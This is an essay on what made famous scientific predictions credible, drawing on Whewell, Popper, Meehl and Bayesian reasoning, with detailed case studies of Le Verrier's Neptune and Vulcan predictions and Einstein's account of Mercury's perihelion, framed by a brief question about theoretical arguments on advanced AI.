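# What made famous scientific predictions succeed, and whether arguments about advanced AI share it

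## Three features that give a prediction its weight

A scientific theory yields a prediction when someone combines it with known facts to work out what an observation should show. Most predictions concern familiar things, such as the time of tomorrow's high tide. A few have concerned things nobody had ever seen, and some of those were right. In 1846, for example, astronomers found the planet Neptune by pointing a telescope at a patch of sky that a calculation from Newton's law of gravitation had picked out. Philosophers of science have argued for nearly two centuries about how much such a success should raise confidence in a theory, and why. The question now also applies to artificial intelligence (AI), because people argue from theory about how AI systems that do not yet exist will behave. A prominent example is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with widely different final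 goals would find the same means useful, such as survival and resources. Anyone who accepts such an argument believes something before it has been observed, as the astronomers who looked for Neptune did, so it helps to know what grounds the astronomers had.

Three features recur in the famous successes. First, the predictors had a well-tested quantitative law, a mathematical relation between measurable quantities that yields a number for a new case. Newton's law, for instance, gives the gravitational pull between any two bodies from their masses and the distance between them. Second, they had a risky observable, a specified observation that would be improbable if the theory were false and that could plainly fail to appear, such as a shift of a stated size in the apparent position of a star near the sun. Third, they had independently tested background assumptions. These are the other assumptions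 needed to derive the prediction, about things like masses, instruments and other laws, and they count as independently tested when the evidence for them does not rely on the theory being tested. For example, an astronomer can check a telescope against marks at known distances on the ground without relying on any theory of gravity.

A further idea is consilience, or agreement between results from different kinds of phenomena, reached by methods unlikely to share the same errors. The physicist Thomas Young, for example, calculated the wavelength of light from the fringes at the edges of shadows and again from the colours of thin films, and got nearly the same figure both times.

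### Where the ideas come from

Whewell (1840), in *The Philosophy of the Inductive Sciences*, held that a good hypothesis ought to predict phenomena that nobody has yet observed, but he did not think that predicting more of the same kind was strong proof. Ancient astronomers used epicycles, circles riding on circles, to predict the dates of eclipses correctly, though their picture of the heavens was false. Whewell put much more weight on a hypothesis that also explains a class of facts its inventor never had in view, which he called "consilience". His example was Newton's universal gravitation. In Whewell's account, the evidence for it came from the way the sun and the planets disturb the motions of the moon and of one another, and the same force also explained the precession of the equinoxes, a slow drift in the direction of the earth's axis that had seemed unrelated. Whewell thought that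 false theories instead become more complicated as they are extended to new facts. The theory that light consists of particles needed a new device for each new class of facts, until its parts "hold together only while" the philosopher who built it "presses them".

Whewell overstated his case when he claimed that consilience had never supported a hypothesis that later turned out false. His other great example was the wave theory of light, and physicists at the time thought light waves travelled through a medium that filled all of space, the ether. Later physicists abandoned the ether but kept the waves. The agreement between different optical effects had supported the mathematics of the theory better than it supported the existence of the ether.

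Karl Popper came to the idea of risk in Vienna in 1919. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1962), he recalls describing a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler, who at once attributed it to feelings of inferiority without having seen the child. Popper objected that Adler could have explained any case. His theory fit a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it as well as a man who dies trying to save one. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, was incompatible with what everybody before Einstein would have expected astronomers to see during an eclipse. Popper concluded that a confirmation should count only if, without the theory, people would have expected the opposite result.

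Imre Lakatos, who developed Popper's approach, argued in *Science as Successful Prediction* (1970) that a theory is acceptable only if it has more corroborated content than its predecessor, which means that it leads to the discovery of novel facts. According to the summary of his talk in the LSE's *Science and Pseudoscience*, he accepted that every theory faces "an ocean of counterexamples", but set against these a few stunning successes such as the return of Halley's comet.

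The American psychologist Paul Meehl argued that a successful prediction counts for more when it covers a smaller part of the possible range. Meehl (1978), in *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks*, imagines a theory of the weather. If it predicts rain some time next April, nobody is impressed when rain falls. If it predicts rain on exactly 7 of the 30 days without saying which, a success looks like luck. If it names the 7 days, people start to listen, and with good reason, since there are 2,035,800 ways to choose 7 days out of 30. Rain comes in spells, so a lucky guess is more likely than that number suggests, but it is still unlikely. A theory that also gives the inches of rain for each day must, in Meehl's phrase, "have a lot going for it".

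Meehl later tried to put numbers on this with an index he considered rough. As Nalborczyk explains in *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science*, the index starts from the *Spielraum*, the range of values that are plausible before anyone applies the theory. The theory's intolerance is 1 minus the share of that range it allows, and its closeness is 1 minus its error as a share of the same range. The index is the product of the two. If IQ scores could plausibly lie anywhere between 55 and 145, the range is 90 points. A theory that predicts a score between 111 and 114 for a person who scores 120 is wrong by 6 points, but its index is about 0.90. A theory that predicts only a score above 100 is right, but its index is 0.50. On Meehl's view, the first theory deserves more attention even though its prediction was slightly off.

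Meehl (1967) had used the same reasoning to criticize his own field in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics*. Better measurement gives a physicist who predicts a number a stiffer test, because smaller errors become visible. It gives a psychologist who predicts only that one group will score higher than another an easier test, because with enough data almost any two groups differ. The chance of a significant difference in the predicted direction then approaches one half, even for a worthless theory. Meehl (1990), in *Appraising and Amending Theories*, supported this with results from a 550-item personality questionnaire. In samples of thousands of people, men and women differed significantly on all but 43 items, though the designers had written fewer than a tenth of the items with sex differences in mind.

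### What a hit is worth

Popper refused to attach probabilities to theories, but Meehl saw that this makes little difference here. Bayesians, who treat degrees of belief as probabilities, also want predictions that would be improbable without the theory. The Bayesian version has the advantage of allowing calculations.

The calculation uses the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable an observation is if the theory is true than if it is false. Multiplying the theory's starting odds by the Bayes factor gives its new odds. A theory with a starting probability, or prior, of 1% has starting odds of 1 to 99.

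If the theory predicts only a direction, and a false theory would get the direction right half the time, a hit has a Bayes factor of 2. It raises the odds from 1:99 to 2:99, a probability of about 2%. If the theory predicts a value so specific that a false theory would match it one time in a hundred, a hit has a Bayes factor of 100 and raises the same starting odds to 100:99, or about 50%. A second, independent hit of the same strength raises them to 10,000:99, or about 99%.

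Consilience depends on that last step, which is also where it is easiest to go wrong. Multiplying the factors is valid only if the two hits would have been independent accidents had the theory been false. Two laboratories that rely on the same faulty table of constants can make the same error. Suppose that half of the one-in-a-hundred chance of a false hit comes from a shared flaw that would produce both hits at once. After one false hit, the other then follows about half the time, so the second hit has a Bayes factor of about 2 and raises the probability from 50% to about 67%. If the shared flaw accounts for all of that chance, the second hit adds no evidence. Even ten agreeing results may be little stronger evidence than one if they share a source of error.

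The figures are assumed, and real cases rarely supply them. The probability of the observation if the theory is false is especially hard to estimate, because it depends on which rival theories are plausible. If a serious rival implies the same number, the observation cannot distinguish between the two, however surprising it seemed beforehand. Calling theories true or false is also a simplification, since Meehl thought probably all theories are false when taken literally, and spoke of nearness to the truth. *Ok I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl* (2026), a blog commentary on his work, recommends that researchers build the best models they can, knowing them to be imperfect, and improve them through many small falsifications.

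### Who takes the blame for a miss

A failed prediction is seldom final in physics, although Popper's account of risk makes it sound so. The French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem had already explained why in *Physical Theory and Experiment*. A physicist never derives a prediction from one hypothesis alone, but also relies on a group of other theories, including those that explain how the instruments work. When the prediction fails, the physicist learns that at least one of these assumptions is wrong, but not which one.

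Duhem's example is an experiment on polarised light, whose vibrations all lie in one direction. F. E. Neumann had proposed that the vibrations run parallel to a certain plane. Otto Wiener deduced that, if so, two beams meeting in a particular arrangement should produce bands of light and dark. He tried it, saw no such bands, and declared Neumann wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that the brightness of light measures the vibration's average energy of motion. Henri Poincaré showed that Neumann's proposal was compatible with Wiener's result if brightness instead measures the energy of deformation. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who must guess where an illness lies from its effects on the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take the watch apart and inspect each wheel.

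This is why it matters whether somebody has tested the background assumptions separately. Suppose a theory has a prior of 50%, the background assumptions are true or false independently of it, and the predicted observation will appear only if both are true. If the background is 95% likely to be true, the observation could fail to appear because the theory is true and the background false (50% × 5%, or 2.5%) or because the theory is false (50%). A failed prediction therefore lowers the theory's probability to 2.5/52.5, or about 5%. If the background is only 30% likely to be true, the first possibility rises to 35%, and the theory's probability falls only to 35/85, or about 41%. In general, if the theory has prior *p* and the background has probability *b* of being true, a failed prediction lowers the theory's probability to *p*(1 − *b*) / (1 − *pb*).

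A theory's defender may be reasonable to blame background assumptions for a failed prediction. Lakatos described research as a "hard core" of claims that scientists protect by adjusting a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions when something goes wrong. Meehl thought this protection was justified only if the theory already had "money in the bank" from predicting things that would otherwise be very strange coincidences. He also wanted each adjustment to lead to new predictions that pass new tests. Popper warned against ad hoc rescues, which explain away one difficulty and have no other testable consequence. The arithmetic supports both Meehl and Popper. A theory that starts at 99% probability because of its past successes still has a probability of about 83% after a failed prediction, if the background assumptions were 95% likely to be true.

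### Does it matter which came first?

Accommodation means fitting a theory to facts already known and used in building it. Most people feel that it counts for less than prediction. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the Field*, illustrate this with three scientists. The first predicts a result and then confirms it. The second obtains the result and adjusts her theory to fit. The third does the same in secret, then publicly "predicts" the result she already has. Everyone agrees that the third scientist cheated, yet it is hard to see what she would gain by it if prediction and accommodation were worth the same.

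The opposing case is also strong. John Stuart Mill, arguing against Whewell, said that successful predictions were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar" and should not impress scientific thinkers. John Maynard Keynes, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), called the special virtue of prediction imaginary. He argued that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason for proposing it, and that this reason strengthens the hypothesis. Syrjänen's *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science* (2022) points out that if Einstein had proposed general relativity after astronomers already knew that light bends, and had used that fact in building it, the theory and the evidence would be the same as they are now. It seems odd that we should then believe the theory less.

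Facts used in building a theory can still support it, though some philosophers once held that they could not, since the theory was bound to fit them. Colin Howson's counterexample is an urn of black and white tickets. Somebody draws a large number of tickets, finds the proportion that are black, and proposes that the whole urn has about that proportion. The data support this hypothesis very well, even though it was built from them. Deborah Mayo makes the same point with a teacher who computes a class's mean test score from the students' scores. The teacher's claim is built to fit the data, and it could hardly be false. Both examples work because nothing else is in doubt. The urn example, for instance, takes for granted that the draws obey the laws of probability.

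Patrick Maher argues that a successful prediction can be evidence that the predictor has a reliable method. In his example, one person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the irregular sequence, and adds that the next toss will be heads. Another writes down all 100 results beforehand and gets the first 99 right. Almost anyone would bet with the second person on the hundredth toss. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about 1 in 630 billion billion billion, so it is far more likely that this person has some reliable method, however unlikely that seemed at the start. Marc Lange replied by changing the example so that the 99 tosses alternate strictly between tails and heads. The person who merely watched is then about as believable as the one who predicted, because anyone can see the pattern. On Lange's view, prediction matters as a sign that the parts of a hypothesis belong together, and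 it loses its value when one can see this directly.

Peter Lipton, Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober think the problem lies in accommodation, or fitting a theory to data already known. Lipton worries about fudging. Chemists who believed that burning bodies give off a substance called phlogiston learned that some bodies gain weight when they burn, and a few proposed that phlogiston has negative weight. This fitted the fact but conflicted with what else they knew about weight. Hitchcock and Sober worry about overfitting. Measurements contain random error, and a curve that passes through every point fits the error as well as the pattern, so it will predict the next measurement badly. A scientist who has not seen the data cannot have fudged or overfitted a theory to match them.

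John Worrall's version is the most useful for judging particular cases. He asks whether the theorist needed the fact to fix something the theory left open. For example, the wave theory of light does not give the wavelength of the yellow light from a sodium lamp. A physicist can pass that light through two slits, measure the spacing of the bright and dark bands, and calculate the wavelength. Some wavelength would have matched any spacing, so the match is no evidence that light is a wave. It supports the completed theory only for someone who already has other grounds for the wave theory. But once the physicist has the wavelength, the pattern from a single slit follows with nothing left to adjust, so that pattern can count fully as evidence for the wave theory. A fact that fixed an open quantity has a Bayes factor of about 1 for the core of the theory, while a fact that followed without adjustment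 can have a large one, even if people had known it for decades.

Most of these writers therefore value prediction as a sign of something else. Roger White partly disagrees. He argues that scientists never fully know how reliable their own methods are, so a successful prediction is still some evidence of that reliability, even for a well-informed judge. Douglas and Magnus think that prediction guards against several faults at once and that no formula can replace it in practice. Syrjänen thinks its advantages are modest, and would rather judge a theory by how accurate, specific and wide-ranging its consequences are, and by how far they extend to situations that have not arisen. History has not settled the matter. The standard example is Mendeleev's prediction of missing chemical elements, and historians still disagree about whether chemists were persuaded by the new elements or by the way his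 table ordered the old ones.

Worrall's test seems the right one to apply to the historical cases, with the date of discovery as a useful check. An outsider can seldom tell how much room a theorist had to adjust a theory to the known facts, but if nobody had yet made the observation, the theorist could not have adjusted the theory to fit it.

The proportion of successes among these cases does not estimate how often theory succeeds in predicting the unseen. Neptune, the bending of starlight, the omega-minus particle and the others are not a random sample of scientific predictions. People still discuss them because they are famous or instructive, while many failures left little trace. Syrjänen makes a related objection to inferring a theory's truth from its success, because over a long period many competing theorists make many attempts, and some will make successful novel predictions without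 being right. This objection is stronger against a correct guess about direction, which many attempts could easily produce, than against a theory that gave the right number to several decimal places.

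## Neptune and Vulcan: one law, one success and one failure

The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier twice used Newton's law of gravitation to predict something nobody had seen. In 1846 he predicted a planet beyond Uranus, and astronomers in Berlin found Neptune on the first night they looked. In 1859 he predicted a planet, or a ring of smaller bodies, between Mercury and the sun. Astronomers searched for it for almost fifty years, but it did not exist. Le Verrier used the same law and method both times, so comparing the two cases helps show what else a prediction needs.

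### Working backwards from Uranus

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781. Astronomers then found in old records that earlier observers had seen it many times since 1690 and taken it for a star. When Alexis Bouvard drew up tables of the planet's motion in 1821, he could not fit a single orbit to both the old and the new observations, so he set the old ones aside. Even so, within a few years Uranus no longer matched his tables, and by 1845 it was about 2 arcminutes from its calculated place, or about a fifteenth of the width of the full moon.

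Krajnović's *The contrivance of Neptune* (2016) lists the explanations astronomers considered for the residuals of Uranus, the gaps between its observed and calculated positions. A comet might have struck Uranus, but a single blow could not explain a motion that kept changing. Neither a resisting medium in space nor a massive moon fitted the data. That left two possibilities: Newton's law might fail so far from the sun, or an unseen planet might be pulling on Uranus. In a paper quoted in Laskar's *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* (2017), Le Verrier said he would alter the law only as a last resort. People had blamed it for unexplained motions before, he wrote, and a closer look at the facts had always proved them wrong.

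Le Verrier began in 1845 by recalculating how Jupiter and Saturn disturb Uranus. He then fitted a new orbit to the observations made since 1781. According to *Le Verrier et l'astronomie des invisibles* (2022), a history from IMCCE, the Paris institute for celestial mechanics, this cut the largest gap between the calculated and observed positions from about 120 arcseconds to 20.5. He still thought that too large.

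Astronomers normally use the known positions and masses of planets to calculate how they disturb one another. Le Verrier then had to work backward from the disturbance in Uranus's motion to the planet causing it. He also did not know what path Uranus would have followed without the disturbance, because every observation already included it. He therefore had to solve for the corrections to Uranus's orbit together with the mass and orbit of the unseen planet. He reasoned that the planet must lie beyond Uranus, since otherwise it would have visibly disturbed Saturn. To simplify the problem, he also assumed that it moved in the plane of the earth's orbit, at about twice Uranus's distance from the sun. He then looked for the mass, position and shape of orbit that left the smallest residuals. The best solution reduced them to 3.4 arcseconds or less.

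Uranus orbits the Sun faster than Neptune does. Neptune's gravity pulled Uranus forward while Uranus was catching up, and held it back after Uranus passed in about 1822. The date of this reversal therefore showed roughly which direction Neptune was in that year.

John Couch Adams, a young Cambridge mathematician, had been working on the same problem since 1843. *An Explanation of the observed Irregularities in the Motion of Uranus*, which he presented after the discovery, describes how he grouped the modern observations into 21 equations and solved them, together with those from the older observations, by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared errors. He too began by assuming a planet at twice Uranus's distance from the Sun.

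Le Verrier published his final figures on 31 August 1846. He gave the planet's position and mass, and predicted a disc 3.3 arcseconds wide, large enough for a good telescope to distinguish from a star. The Paris Observatory did not look for the planet, so on 18 September he wrote to Johann Galle, an assistant at the Berlin Observatory. Galle received the letter on 23 September and searched that night with a student, Heinrich d'Arrest. They could not find a disc, so d'Arrest suggested using a new star chart. Galle read out the positions of the stars he saw, and d'Arrest checked them against the chart. They found one that was not on it, and by the next night it had moved.

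Neptune was 52 arcminutes from its predicted position by Le Verrier's own comparison, and 58 by the modern recalculation in DIO's *Within One Degree*. A random guess along the band of sky where the planets move would fall within a degree of a given planet about once in 180 tries. So even for someone who already believed an undiscovered planet existed, the direction alone gives a Bayes factor of about 180 in favour of the calculation over a lucky guess.

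The prediction could also easily have gone untested. James Challis, who was searching in Cambridge using Adams's and Le Verrier's results, recorded the planet on 4 and 12 August without recognising it. Johann Encke, the director of the Berlin Observatory, told Le Verrier he did not think anyone would have found it without the chart.

### The borrowed distance

Once astronomers had tracked Neptune for a few months and found an old sighting from 1795, they could calculate its real orbit, which differed from the orbits Le Verrier and Adams had predicted. The figures below come from Krajnović and DIO, and those for Adams are from his second solution. Distances are in astronomical units (AU), the average distance from the earth to the sun. Eccentricity measures how far an orbit departs from a circle, which has an eccentricity of 0.

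| | Le Verrier | Adams | Neptune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the sun (AU) | 36.2 | 37.3 | 30.1 |
| Time to orbit the sun (years) | 217 | 227 | 165 |
| Eccentricity | 0.108 | 0.121 | 0.009 |
| Mass (sun = 1) | 0.00011 | 0.00015 | 0.00005 |
| Direction from the sun, 23 September 1846 | 325°58′ | 329°27′ | 326°57′ |

Only the predicted direction was close. Le Verrier had put Neptune's average distance from the Sun between 35.04 and 37.90 AU, and the true value is far outside that range.

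The trouble started with Neptune's distance, which neither man had derived from Newton's law. In MacTutor's *John Couch Adams' account of the discovery of Neptune*, Adams explains that he had to assume some distance to begin, and that "Bode's law" made twice that of Uranus seem probable. This was the Titius–Bode rule, which Johann Titius published in 1766 and Johann Bode made popular. It gives the planets' distances in AU as 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ, where *n* is 0 for Venus, 1 for the earth, 2 for Mars and so on. Mercury gets 0.4 alone. The formula fitted the six planets then known, provided that the place at *n* = 3 stayed empty, but nobody had a physical reason why planets should be spaced this way.

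The rule then made two successful predictions. It gives 19.6 AU for the place after Saturn, and Uranus turned out to be at 19.2. It gives 2.8 AU for the empty place between Mars and Jupiter, and in 1801 astronomers found the asteroid Ceres at 2.77. According to *John Couch Adams* (2020), these successes led people to treat a curiosity as a "law". But the rule gives 38.8 AU for the next place, and Neptune is at 30.1.

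Statisticians have disagreed about how strongly the Titius-Bode rule's successes support it. *Fitting random stable solar systems to Titius-Bode laws* describes one analysis that found the planets' distances 300 to 700 times more probable if the rule was real than if it was an accident. Another put the ratio at about 1. Bradley Efron objected that the choice of rival hypothesis matters. The gaps between neighbouring planets nearly always grow with distance from the sun, so he argued that the rule should be tested against a rival that also has growing gaps. The choice is especially open here because no theory limits what the rivals could be. However strong the rule's earlier record was, it included no mechanism that an astronomer could have used to predict where the pattern would stop.

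Le Verrier predicted the right place in the sky for Neptune even though he put the planet a little too far away and made it too massive. In *Sur la planète Neptune*, his 1848 reply to critics, he explained that an error in mass could offset an error in distance, but nothing could offset an error in direction, which would have spoiled the fit. As Laskar notes, the main disturbance is proportional to the planet's mass and shrinks with the cube of its distance. A planet 20% too far away would therefore need about 1.7 times the mass to have the same effect, and Le Verrier's planet had about twice Neptune's mass. The predicted orbit's eccentricity also helped, because it brought the planet in to about 32 AU during the decades when Uranus passed it. At that distance the predicted planet moved at 5.52 km/s, close to Neptune's 5.43, so it kept pace with the real planet for a while.

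Luck alone would hardly have kept Le Verrier's predicted planet close to the real Neptune for decades. From 1812 to 1842, when Neptune noticeably disturbed Uranus, the error in direction fell from 3.7 degrees to 0.2. DIO also reports a modern reconstruction in which more exact mathematics reduces the 1846 error to 16 arcminutes, an improvement there would be no reason to expect if the prediction had been a lucky guess. The Harvard mathematician Benjamin Peirce, who called the discovery a "happy accident", had a point about the date, because the predicted and real planets later drift apart, and Le Verrier's own table gives an error of 4 degrees for 1857.

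The agreement between Adams and Le Verrier persuaded George Airy, the Astronomer Royal, to push for the Cambridge search, but it was weaker evidence than he thought. They worked separately, but they used the same law, much the same observations and the same borrowed distance for the planet, so they shared an error. Adams also had trouble settling on an answer. In September 1846 he correctly shortened the distance further, but the position he then thought probable was about 11 degrees off. He did not know that the equations become unreliable near 35.3 AU, where the unseen planet would take two and a half times as long as Uranus to circle the sun, so he could not safely extend a solution from outside that distance to inside it.

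### Mercury and the planet that was not there

Mercury's orbit is an ellipse, and its perihelion, the point nearest the sun, moves slowly around the sun. The pull of the other planets causes most of this movement. In 1859 Le Verrier calculated that together they should move the perihelion about 527 arcseconds a century.

He checked this against 21 transits of Mercury across the sun's face that astronomers had timed between 1697 and 1848. The timings are precise because observers can see when the planet's edge touches the sun's. The calculation did not fit them, but when Le Verrier added 38 arcseconds a century to the movement of the perihelion, it fitted all of them to within a second. Over a century, the extra movement is about a fiftieth of the width of the full moon.

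Le Verrier looked for an ordinary cause. Raising the mass of Venus by a tenth would have been enough, but it would also have changed the tilt of the earth's axis faster than astronomers observed. That left unseen matter inside Mercury's orbit. According to *A special centennial* (Sheehan and Misch, 2016), a history of the search, Le Verrier doubted from the start that this could be a single planet. At 0.17 AU from the sun, it would have needed about the mass of Mercury, and people should have noticed it shining brightly during eclipses or crossing the sun. He thought a ring of small bodies was more likely.

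Then Edmond Lescarbault, a country doctor and amateur astronomer, wrote to say that he had seen a small round body cross the sun on 26 March 1859. Le Verrier visited him without warning on 31 December, questioned him closely and came away convinced. He calculated an orbit, and the supposed planet was soon named Vulcan. *Mercury's Perihelion* (Pollock, 2003) gives the orbit as 0.147 AU from the sun, with a year of under 20 days. Emmanuel Liais, an astronomer in Brazil who disliked Le Verrier, said he had been watching the sun at the same moment and had seen nothing unusual. Other reports existed already. *Prehistory of Transit Searches* (2018) mentions a list, compiled in 1879, of supposed transits by unknown bodies between 1761 and 1865.

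Astronomers could search for Vulcan close to the sun during the few minutes of a total eclipse. They did not see it in 1860, 1868 or 1869. In 1878 James Watson, observing from Wyoming, reported two unknown reddish objects near the sun, and Lewis Swift's report from Colorado seemed to confirm his. But after both men corrected their positions, the reports no longer agreed, and together they implied either four new planets or none. Watson had marked his positions in pencil on cardboard circles attached to the telescope, in the dim light of the eclipse. His rival Christian Peters argued that Watson had seen two ordinary stars in the constellation Cancer, and most astronomers accepted this.

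Edward Holden searched again in 1883, found nothing and declared the matter settled. The Lick Observatory in California still built special cameras and took them to eclipses in 1901 and 1905, but clouds and dust interfered. In 1908 Charles Perrine used them on a Pacific island to photograph 300 stars near the sun, down to the ninth magnitude, which is much too faint for the naked eye to see. He matched all of them to known stars.

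Simon Newcomb repeated the calculation in 1882, confirming the residual and raising it to 43 arcseconds. In 1915 Albert Einstein derived the same figure from general relativity, his new theory of gravity, without assuming any hidden matter.

### Where the two cases part

Both times, Le Verrier started from a discrepancy between a planet's observed and predicted motion that was too large to be measurement error. He assumed Newton's law, ruled out the other causes he could think of and inferred that unseen matter was the cause. Others were able to check both inferences with telescopes.

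Newton's law had an excellent record. Smith, in *Closing the Loop*, writes that by 1887 no scientific theory had faced more extensive or more stringent tests. But those tests supported the law only to the precision they reached, and a rough comparison shows that Le Verrier needed the law to be much more accurate to infer Vulcan than to infer Neptune. Between 1781 and 1845 Uranus moved about a million arcseconds around the sun, and the largest residual was 20.5 arcseconds, or about 1 part in 48,000. Mercury goes around the sun 415 times in a century, or about 540 million arcseconds, and the residual was 38 arcseconds, or about 1 part in 14 million. Inferring Neptune therefore meant assuming that the law was accurate to a few parts in 100,000, while inferring Vulcan meant assuming that it was accurate to better than 1 part in 10 million, very near the sun.

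No one had checked either assumption where Le Verrier used it. Uranus was the most distant planet known, so no other planet could test the law that far out, and some people suspected that gravity worked differently there. But a discrepancy as large as that of Uranus would have stood out in any other planet's motion, and Le Verrier wrote in 1845 that astronomers were not used to such failures. In Mercury's case, no other planet could have shown the fault. Venus and the earth are farther from the sun, and the effect on them is much smaller, at 8.6 and 3.8 arcseconds a century according to Sheehan and Misch.

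The Vulcan prediction was also less specific. The residuals of Uranus rose and fell over decades, and the shape of that curve determined Neptune's direction in the sky. Mercury's residual was a steady drift, described by a single number. As *The Planet Nine Hypothesis* (2019) shows, that number gives only one relation between Vulcan's mass and its distance from the sun, so a lighter planet farther out would explain the drift as well as a heavier one closer in. The number does not give Vulcan's position. Le Verrier could tell Galle where to point his telescope to find Neptune, but he could only tell the eclipse observers to look for Vulcan near the sun.

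This made it hard for any single search to refute him. Suppose, for illustration, that an astronomer in 1859 gives a 90% probability to hidden matter and 10% to a fault in Newton's law, and that each search would find the matter, if it existed, four times out of five. If the searches are independent, one failure lowers the probability of hidden matter to 64%, a second to 26% and a third to about 7%. The real searches were weaker evidence, since clouds spoiled some and a ring of small bodies could escape others. In 1896 Hugo von Seeliger proposed that the matter was fine dust around the sun, and even Newcomb accepted that this could save Newton's law. The failed searches alone did not settle whether the law was at fault, as Duhem would have expected.

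### Could anyone have known in 1859?

Nobody in 1859 had good reason to think that Newton's law was wrong. Hidden matter had recently explained the irregularities in Uranus's orbit. Friedrich Bessel had also inferred from a wobble in the motion of the star Sirius that it had an unseen companion, and astronomers saw the companion in January 1862. Hidden matter was the right explanation in both cases, but it was the wrong one in the case of Vulcan.

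Physicists now often treat a law as an effective theory, an approximation that holds within a certain range and has small corrections outside it. Wells (2011), in *When effective theories predict*, argues that people who had thought of Newton's law this way would have expected a small extra movement of Mercury's perihelion, and could have estimated its rough size long before Einstein's calculation. This may be right as physics, but it relies on a way of thinking that came much later. An astronomer of 1859 who expected Newton's law to need some correction would still have had to choose between that explanation and a planet, and the planet was easier to test.

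Astronomers could have known that the law was untested at the required precision by dividing the residual by the length of Mercury's path, both of which they had. This was a reason to be less sure of Vulcan than of Neptune, though it did not show that Vulcan didn't exist. Another reason was that nobody had seen so bright an object, which puzzled Le Verrier himself. He still believed in Vulcan when he died in 1877.

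Suspecting that Newton's law was wrong was also not enough to replace it. In that law, gravity weakens with the square of the distance, an exponent of exactly 2. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall showed that an exponent of 2.00000016 would produce Mercury's extra 43 arcseconds. But Hall had chosen the exponent to fit that number, so the fit was no evidence for the change, and astronomers soon found that the altered law gave the wrong motion for the moon.

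## General relativity: Mercury's orbit and the bending of starlight

Einstein completed his general theory of relativity in November 1915. It accounted for an unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit of 43 arcseconds a century, which astronomers had once blamed on an unseen planet they called Vulcan. It also predicted how far the sun should bend the light of stars that appear close to its edge. British astronomers first measured this bending during an eclipse in 1919, and Einstein became famous. The same equations gave both figures, but astronomers had known about Mercury's shift for decades before the theory existed, so the two results are useful for asking how much it matters whether a prediction comes before the measurement.

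### What was already in place

In Newton's physics, the sun pulls on a planet. In general relativity, the sun's mass curves spacetime, the four-dimensional combination of space and time, and both planets and light follow the straightest paths available through it. The idea was radical, but Einstein could calculate numerical predictions from it using assumptions that others had already tested.

Einstein showed that the equations of general relativity reduce to Newton's when gravity is weak and bodies move much more slowly than light. The difference between the two theories at a distance *r* from the sun depends on the ratio GM/(c²r), where G is Newton's gravitational constant, M is the sun's mass and c is the speed of light. For the sun, GM/c² is only 1.477 km. Mercury is about 58 million km away, so the ratio there is about 1 part in 39 million. The new theory therefore fitted the observations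 that had long supported Newton's law about as well as Newton's law did.

Einstein also started from the equality of inertial mass, which measures how hard it is to accelerate a body, and gravitational mass, which measures how strongly gravity acts on it. Because they are equal, all bodies fall alike in a vacuum, which Newton could not explain. If everything falls alike, gravity can be a feature of spacetime instead of a force on each body. By 1890 the physicist Loránd Eötvös had tested the equality with a torsion balance, a rod that hangs from a fine wire and carries different materials at its ends. The earth's gravity acts on their gravitational mass, and the centrifugal force from the earth's rotation depends on their inertial mass, so a mismatch would have twisted the wire. He found no mismatch to within about 1 part in 20 million.

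The 43 arcseconds is a remainder, so it depended on the masses assigned to the planets. Bertschinger and Taylor (2020), in *Advance of Mercury's Perihelion*, say that Mercury's nearest point to the sun advances 574 arcseconds a century, and that the pull of the other planets explains 531 of them. (Some accounts, such as Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Precession of the perihelion of Mercury*, start from 5,600 because they include the apparent motion caused by observing from a moving earth.) If the planets' combined effect had been about 8% larger than calculated, it would have explained the whole advance. But astronomers had worked out the planets' masses from the orbits of moons and from the way planets disturb one another. As Le Verrier had found with Venus, they could not change a mass to fit Mercury's orbit without contradicting other observations.

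### Working out Mercury's advance

Mercury moves in and out as it circles the sun. If the two were alone, then under Newton's law one in-and-out cycle would take exactly as long as one trip around, and the planet would always come closest to the sun at the same place. In general relativity these times differ. Bertschinger and Taylor show that, for a nearly circular orbit of radius *r*, the planet goes around faster than Newton's law implies by a fraction 3GM/(2c²r), and moves in and out more slowly by the same fraction. When it returns to its nearest point, it has therefore gone 3GM/(c²r) of a turn too far. A full turn is 2π radians, so the excess is 6πGM/(c²r). For an oval orbit, a(1 − e²) replaces *r*, where *a* is the average distance from the sun and *e* is the eccentricity:

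advance per orbit = 6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

For Mercury, a(1 − e²) is 55.44 million km. Multiplying 6π by 1.477 km and dividing by that distance gives 5.02 × 10⁻⁷ radians, or 0.1036 arcseconds per orbit. Mercury completes 414.9 orbits a century, so the total is 42.98 arcseconds per century. MathPages' *Conquering the Perihelion* derives the same formula by Einstein's longer method, an integral along the planet's path.

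Einstein could not have adjusted anything to reach this number. His paper, translated by Janssen and Renn (2021) in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*, gives the advance as 24π³a²/(T²c²(1 − e²)), where a is the planet's mean distance from the sun, T is the length of its year, e is the eccentricity of its orbit and c is the speed of light. Scientists had measured all four for other purposes. The formula doesn't need separate values for the gravitational constant G and the sun's mass M, because only their product matters, and a and T fix it through GM = 4π²a³/T². The theory's equations did have one constant, but Einstein had to set it so that they agreed with Newton's law where gravity is weak. He added a second, the cosmological constant, in 1917, but it is far too small to matter for planets. Le Verrier, by contrast, could fit Mercury's orbit with different masses for Vulcan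 by changing its assumed distance from the sun, and Asaph Hall could choose the exponent in Newton's law of gravity.

On 18 November 1915 Einstein told the Prussian Academy of Sciences that his theory gave an extra advance of 43 arcseconds a century for Mercury's orbit, against an observed 45 ± 5. The agreement was worse for the earth and Mars, where astronomers had reported unexplained advances of 11 and 9 arcseconds and his formula gave 4 and 1. He gave these observations little weight, because both orbits are so nearly circular that it is hard to tell where they come nearest the sun. He published the final form of his equations a week later, but the change made no difference in the empty space around the sun, so his result for Mercury still held. The astronomer Karl Schwarzschild soon found an exact solution, which confirmed Einstein's approximate one.

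### The draft that gave 18

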